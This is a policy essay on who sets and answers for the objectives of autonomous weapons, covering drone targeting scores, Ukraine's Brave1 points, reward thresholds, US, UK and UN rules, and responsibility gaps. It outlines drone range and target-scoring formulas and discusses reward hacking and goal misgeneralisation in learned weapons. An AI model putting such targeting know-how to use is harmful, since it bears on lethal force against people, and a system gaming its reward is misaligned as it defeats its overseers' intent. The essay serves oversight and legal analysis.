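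Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the company's software works. The account names a different drone and different targets from the press reports, so it may concern another flight. A network trained in advance detects vehicles in the camera images. The software then estimates each vehicle's distance from its known size:

distance = focal length × real size / size in the image

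For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an 8-metre vehicle that spans 100 pixels is 80 metres away. Combining many images brought the position estimate within 1–2 metres of the true position. A weighted formula ranks the targets, and the drone steers towards the one with the highest score. If it loses sight of that target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.

The system, as described, does not learn from reward, but whoever sets the weights still writes its objective. Scaleout does not give the formula. If it multiplied a target's value by the detector's confidence, a radar vehicle worth 10 and detected with 60% confidence would score 6, and a truck worth 5 and detected with 95% confidence would score 4.75. The drone would attack the radar vehicle despite the lower confidence, unless a separate constraint set a minimum above 60%. One safety advantage of this design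 over a learned policy is that no training process searches for unexpected ways to raise the score.

Distinction between civilians and military targets depends largely on the area drawn on the map, as it depended on the closed road in the truck example. Whoever draws the area is in effect vouching that few civilians are inside it. That assurance weakens as the area gets larger and the flight gets longer, because people can move into the area after the drone has taken off.

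The detector also stays fixed only between updates. Scaleout's system can retrain it on what battalions record in the field and send the new version to whole swarms without manual work, so the detector a swarm is using may differ from the one examined in a weapons review.

Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia already lets software choose targets in places where civilians live. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The investigators say that AI selected the final target. In the wreckage they found an Nvidia computer module containing readable, unencrypted object-recognition code, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Such code can reveal which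 objects a drone was looking for. But recognising a petrol station does not establish whether an army uses it, and the software cannot weigh the harm to people nearby unless someone has built in a way to estimate it.

### Points for human drone crews

Ukraine has also assigned point values to targets to reward its human drone crews. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in an online market called Brave1. In 2025, a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a mobile rocket launcher up to 50. Crews must submit video of each hit.

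Officials adjust the points to influence what crews attack, much as an engineer adjusts the weights in a reward. Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw the scheme as digital minister, told Politico in 2025 that the number of Russian soldiers killed doubled within a month after officials raised the points for each kill from two to six. This is consistent with crews changing their targets, but the figure comes from the scheme's organiser, and drone supply and Russian tactics also change from month to month.

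Some crews reportedly exploited the scheme in ways that resemble reward hacking. A soldier told the BBC in July 2025 that units spent time claiming one another's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Points can also encourage restraint. The scheme came to award about ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. But the law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered, regardless of how many points a capture earns.

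The videos are also useful for training AI, because each one comes with a record of what the target was and whether the crew hit it. The effect of the points on systems trained this way can so far only be inferred. Crews have most reason to submit videos of successful strikes on valuable targets. They have no such reason to submit video of a tractor that they mistook for a military vehicle and then left alone, though a detector needs examples like that to learn to tell civilian objects from military ones. Developers who train only on the submitted videos would face the same shortage of failure examples that weakens robot reward models.

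## Who sets, tests and answers for the objectives of military robots

The Ukrainian officials who set the points for destroying a tank can see the whole scheme and change it themselves. But the objective of a weapon trained by machine learning usually passes through several organisations, each of which sees only part of it.

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and destroys mobile radars. It requires the drone to destroy 90% of the radars in an area within 30 minutes, with fewer than 1% of its attacks hitting anything else. The supplier's engineers need a number for each outcome, so they write a reward of 20 for destroying a radar, −200 for destroying a civilian vehicle and 0 for holding fire. If the chance that a vehicle is civilian is p, attacking it has an expected reward of

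20 × (1 − p) − 200 × p

which is positive whenever p is below 20/220, or about 9%. A policy that maximises this reward will attack a vehicle that has an 8% chance of being civilian. The drone can still meet the requirement if most vehicles are easy to identify, because the 1% is an average over all attacks. But nobody in the army chose 9%, and the engineers may not have worked it out either.

### From the requirement to the attack

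The table follows the objective from the army's planners to the drone's operator. The details differ between countries and contracts.

| Step | What it adds to the objective | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The task and the acceptable error rate | Military planners | Bidders, testers |
| Contract | What the supplier earns money for and must hand over | Procurement officials and the supplier | Both parties |
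| Training | Reward, training data and simulator | The supplier's engineers | The supplier, and the buyer if the contract allows it |
| Testing | Test conditions and pass mark | The test organisation | The buyer, and usually the supplier |
| Legal review | Limits on how and where forces may use the weapon | Government lawyers and the officials they advise | The government |
| Rules of engagement | When force is allowed in this operation | Commanders and political leaders | The units involved, rarely the supplier |
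| Operation | Area, target type and time limit | The operator, within the rules | The operator and commander |

The contract largely determines whether anyone outside the company sees the reward. At a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A buyer that wants the reward, the training data and every earlier version of the policy has the most leverage before it signs.

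The US Air Force has moved from individual vendors' systems to a modular software framework that the government owns, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*. Owning the framework should make it easier to replace a supplier, but it does not let the government see what the supplier rewarded in training.

Testers can measure how often the drone hits the wrong thing, but rare errors take many trials to rule out. A drone with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of making 300 attacks without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The army therefore needs roughly 300 flawless attacks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If every vehicle on the range was easy to identify, the test didn't show what the drone does when a vehicle has an 8% chance of being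 civilian. A reviewer with access to the reward could easily calculate the 9% threshold.

Rules of engagement are set after training and can change overnight. Suppose a commander near a town wants the drone to hold fire unless the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is below 0.5%. As with Centaur, the drone can follow such an order only if its training or separate software allows for it, which depends on decisions the supplier made years earlier.

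The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* similarly concludes that human oversight cannot fully compensate for a design that makes distinction and proportionality hard to apply reliably. Developers can therefore help reduce legal risk by building in ways for a person to supervise the weapon, adding software that checks its behaviour while it runs, and carrying out documented tests.

### US Directive 3000.09

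The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and judgement does not require manual control. A commander who understands how the radar drone works and sends it to a particular ridge for half an hour might satisfy the rule without approving each attack. That commander's case would be weaker if nobody had explained the 9% threshold, because the directive also expects training that helps commanders and operators understand what the system can and cannot do.

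Weapons covered by the directive need two rounds of senior approval in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a system before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reward may not exist at the first approval, since engineers usually write and revise it during development. The officials can ask about it at the second approval, but by then the engineers may have spent years training the system.

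The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it might not cover a scouting robot that only recommends targets, even if crews nearly always accept its recommendations.

Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. If machine learning changes the system's operating state, the system must go through testing and evaluation again.

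That rule makes it hard to field a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because each update would produce an untested system. A frozen policy that the supplier retrains between missions fits the rule much better, since the army can test each version. At 300 attacks per version, though, weekly updates would require more than 15,000 test attacks a year, most of which would have to be simulated. Testers would also need to compare each version with the first one approved to catch gradual drift.

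The directive focuses on performance, but it offers an indirect way to examine the reward. It requires the use of AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, adopted in 2020, one of which calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. A reviewer could reasonably argue that the reward is part of the design, but the public rules do not clearly require anyone to ask for it.

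According to the Congressional Research Service, the latest version of the directive as of March 2026 dated from January 2023. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in July for an update to the directive's definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement by early December. A very recent revision might not be public yet, since the department has 30 days to notify Congress's defence committees of a change.

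The organisations around the directive are changing faster. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, intended to deal with a procurement system that cannot keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By 2 December an internal memo had set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If one command both writes the requirements and presses for fast delivery, the testers and senior reviewers will need enough independence to delay a weapon that the command wants.

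### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy directs the ministry's teams on governance, development and assurance throughout an AI system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI. Britain also says it will keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American one.

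JSP 936 is much broader than Directive 3000.09, since it covers AI for logistics and office work as well as weapons. It deals with development as well as test results, so British officials have fairly good grounds to ask how a supplier chose its reward. The ministry seldom publishes its assessments of particular weapons, so it is unknown how often officials ask.

Much less is public about China and Russia. In papers for the UN talks, China lists five features of autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition addresses learning after launch more directly than the American policy does. But if a weapon must have all five features, a supplier can avoid the category by adding an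 off switch. China has published little about how it tests its own systems or who approves them.

Russia maintains that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Outsiders have learned about some of its systems mainly from wreckage, as with the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. They usually cannot tell from recovered code what a weapon's developers rewarded or which tests the weapon passed.

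### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This applies to every new weapon, whether or not it learns. China, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts a similar review as a matter of policy.

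The reviewers are usually government lawyers with technical advisers. They can approve a weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using the radar drone where civilian vehicles are common. Article 36 doesn't specify a method, and states don't have to publish the results. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a regular procedure.

A legal review of a learned weapon applies to one version of its policy under the conditions its developers tested, whereas a lawyer who reviews a rifle can generally assume that the next one produced will behave the same way. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN talks, would have states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. That would plainly cover a new reward. A small retraining run is harder to classify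 because it might leave average accuracy unchanged but still cause the weapon to mistake one kind of civilian truck for a military one. Finding out whether a change is significant requires testing, so a sensible procedure would test every update and send only some of them for legal review.

Article 36 allows reviewers to examine the reward, and in the radar example they would have good reason to, because the 9% threshold is directly relevant to whether the drone can distinguish military from civilian targets. But the article does not mention training objectives, and a reviewer who receives only test reports cannot find the threshold. As far as the public can tell, all these procedures permit examining the reward but do not clearly require it.

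Examining the reward is also not enough by itself. The policy may have learned a different goal, or the detector's probabilities may be wrong, so that a vehicle it rates as 2% likely to be civilian is really 20% likely to be. Reviewers need to examine the reward to decide which situations to test, and then run the tests to see what the policy does in them.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts did most of the detailed work. It met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, and on the last day it adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible agreement.

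The report treats an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without any action by its operator. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what the system can do, not what it was designed to do. He also said that an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks for a drone to attack has chosen the targets, whereas a drone told to attack any tank in a district chooses them itself and so falls under the definition.

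Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the UN definition may be wider than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be functionally integrated, while the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. A distant sensor or a data-analysis program might count as part of a weapon because it could contribute to an attack, and might need an Article 36 review. The chair considered the two wordings equivalent. If Sari is right, a scouting robot that the US directive doesn't cover could still fall under the UN definition.

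The provisions on learning are narrower. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep a measure allowing only a human to change the target and mission parameters. Its summary does not mention machine learning, so the adopted report may no longer mention it.

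How this provision applies depends on what counts as a mission parameter. Suppose the radar drone adjusts its detector in flight after seeing a new type of camouflage. Its mission is still to attack radars in a certain area until a certain time, but it now counts different vehicles as radars. No parameter has changed if the term is read literally, but one has if the reading considers effects, because the drone has changed its own targets. Retraining between missions would raise no problem under the provision, as long as a person decided to install the update.

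Türkiye recorded a fairly permissive reading of the provision. Its delegate said the provision did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a person had authorised. She added that the report should not require states to share source code or training data. A state that accepts the UN text can therefore keep its weapons' rewards secret from other governments, which would have to rely on its assurances or on what they observed of the weapons in use.

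A separate provision may limit learning more strictly. The July 2026 draft of the report prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also called for predictable, traceable and explainable operation, and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. A weapon that rewrote its policy after launch would have trouble meeting these requirements even if its mission parameters never changed.

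The Red Cross also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. To show what could go wrong without the second rule, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Even a detector that has learned to recognise tanks cannot tell from the shape of a bus who is riding in it. Earlier drafts contained a limit like the second rule, and removing it makes the decision depend more on the weapon's estimate of how people are using an object.

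### The November review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

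Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Türkiye had also opposed using the expert group's work as a basis for a binding instrument.

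Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and campaigners described the outcome as the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable. The experts' mandate, which previously covered only elements of an instrument, now covers the instrument itself. But the convention works by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

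Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They could then write stricter rules without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, probably including some of the largest producers of autonomous weapons. Campaigners reply that the earlier bans also put pressure on states that never joined, though militaries may give up mines more readily than a technology they expect to need everywhere.

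### May a supplier restrict how the military uses its AI?

The talks in Geneva concern limits that governments might accept from each other, but a US company has also tried to set limits on its own government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its general-purpose AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

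Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

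Supporters of the government's position argue that elected leaders and military law should decide how forces use a tool they have bought. A commander could be in danger if a supplier withdrew or altered the model during an operation. But the company that trained a model may know best where it is unreliable, and a buyer that dislikes the company's terms can go to a competitor. A company, like a person, can also have moral reasons not to take part in some uses.

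Neither ruling decides who may write the reward for a weapon, whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful, or who would answer for its mistakes. Claude is a general model and does not come with a policy for steering a drone, although Scout AI's test showed that a large language model can plan a strike and assign the tasks to smaller models.

The security argument in the September ruling could still matter for robots. A company that retrains a drone's policy and sends out monthly updates has much more direct influence over an attack than a company with a list of forbidden uses. An army concerned about this might demand frozen versions, its own copy of the training software and the right to approve every update, which would also give it access to the reward. If it only removed restrictions from the contract, it could still receive a policy trained on the supplier's preferences, which might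 make the drone too cautious for the army's purposes or too ready to fire.

### Who answers for a learned objective?

Suppose the radar drone destroys a fire engine with a raised ladder and kills its crew. The detector had estimated an 8% chance that the vehicle was civilian, so attacking had the highest expected reward. The engineers never saw the fire engine, the officials approved a drone that had passed its tests, and the commander believed that fewer than 1% of attacks would go wrong.

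The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are normally responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does, but the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to do either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice that neither made, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

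One reply is that developers can predict the kind of behaviour in much of this, even when nobody can foresee the particular accident. Whoever chose rewards of 20 and −200 also accepted a 9% risk, knowingly or not. Luo and colleagues used a check on the drawer robot to predict, before training, which mistake would become more common. As such checks become ordinary practice, a developer who skips them will find it harder to claim that a failure was unforeseeable. The reply is weaker for goal misgeneralisation, because inspecting the reward does not reveal it.

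Criminal law would still often leave nobody guilty. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes. Commanders can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but only if a person committed the crime, and a drone is not a person. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. A commander who sent the drone into a busy town might meet that standard if they knew about the 9% threshold, but probably not if they had never heard of it. The law may therefore give commanders a reason not to ask how a weapon was trained, unless the rules require someone to tell them.

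Suppliers can have a similar incentive. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a supplier good reason to disclose any reward hacking it has found, but a supplier that never looked has nothing to disclose. A contract can correct this by requiring suppliers to look, for instance by asking for a list of the wrong outcomes that engineers tested for and how much reward each one earned.

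States can be responsible even where no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof goes further and proposes that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof that anyone was at fault. This would help the fire crew's families and give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons. Critics can object that victims can seldom sue a foreign army, and that payment from a treasury may have little effect on the engineers and officers who made the decisions.

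The disagreement is partly about whether justice requires a guilty person. Defective shells and honest mistakes also kill people in war, and the law does not hold someone criminally responsible for every such death. Weapons with learned behaviour become a special problem if they make deaths for which no one is guilty much more common, or if organisations use the machine's complexity to hide decisions that people made.

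The December 2025 UN draft starts from the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It would have states keep weapons within a responsible human chain of command and investigate incidents that may involve violations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the principle. To apply it to the fire engine, investigators would have to find out which decision caused the attack:

- If similar mistakes earned a positive reward in training, the people who wrote and approved the reward have to explain it.
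- If they earned a negative reward and the drone made them anyway, the investigation should turn to the training conditions, the tests and the decision to use the drone outside them.
- If the detector's 8% was badly wrong, the fault may lie in its training data or in the way engineers checked its probabilities.
- If the operator drew the target area around a fire station, the operator and commander may be responsible whatever the reward was.

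Several of these can be true at once. Investigators can tell which are true only if someone has kept the exact version of the policy, its reward, the training data and the drone's records from the flight. A Reward Report with a named official's approval for each change would make the first question much easier to answer. But a junior official could become a scapegoat for approving weights they had neither the time nor the training to check, so the official would need the power to refuse approval and access to engineers who do not work for the supplier.
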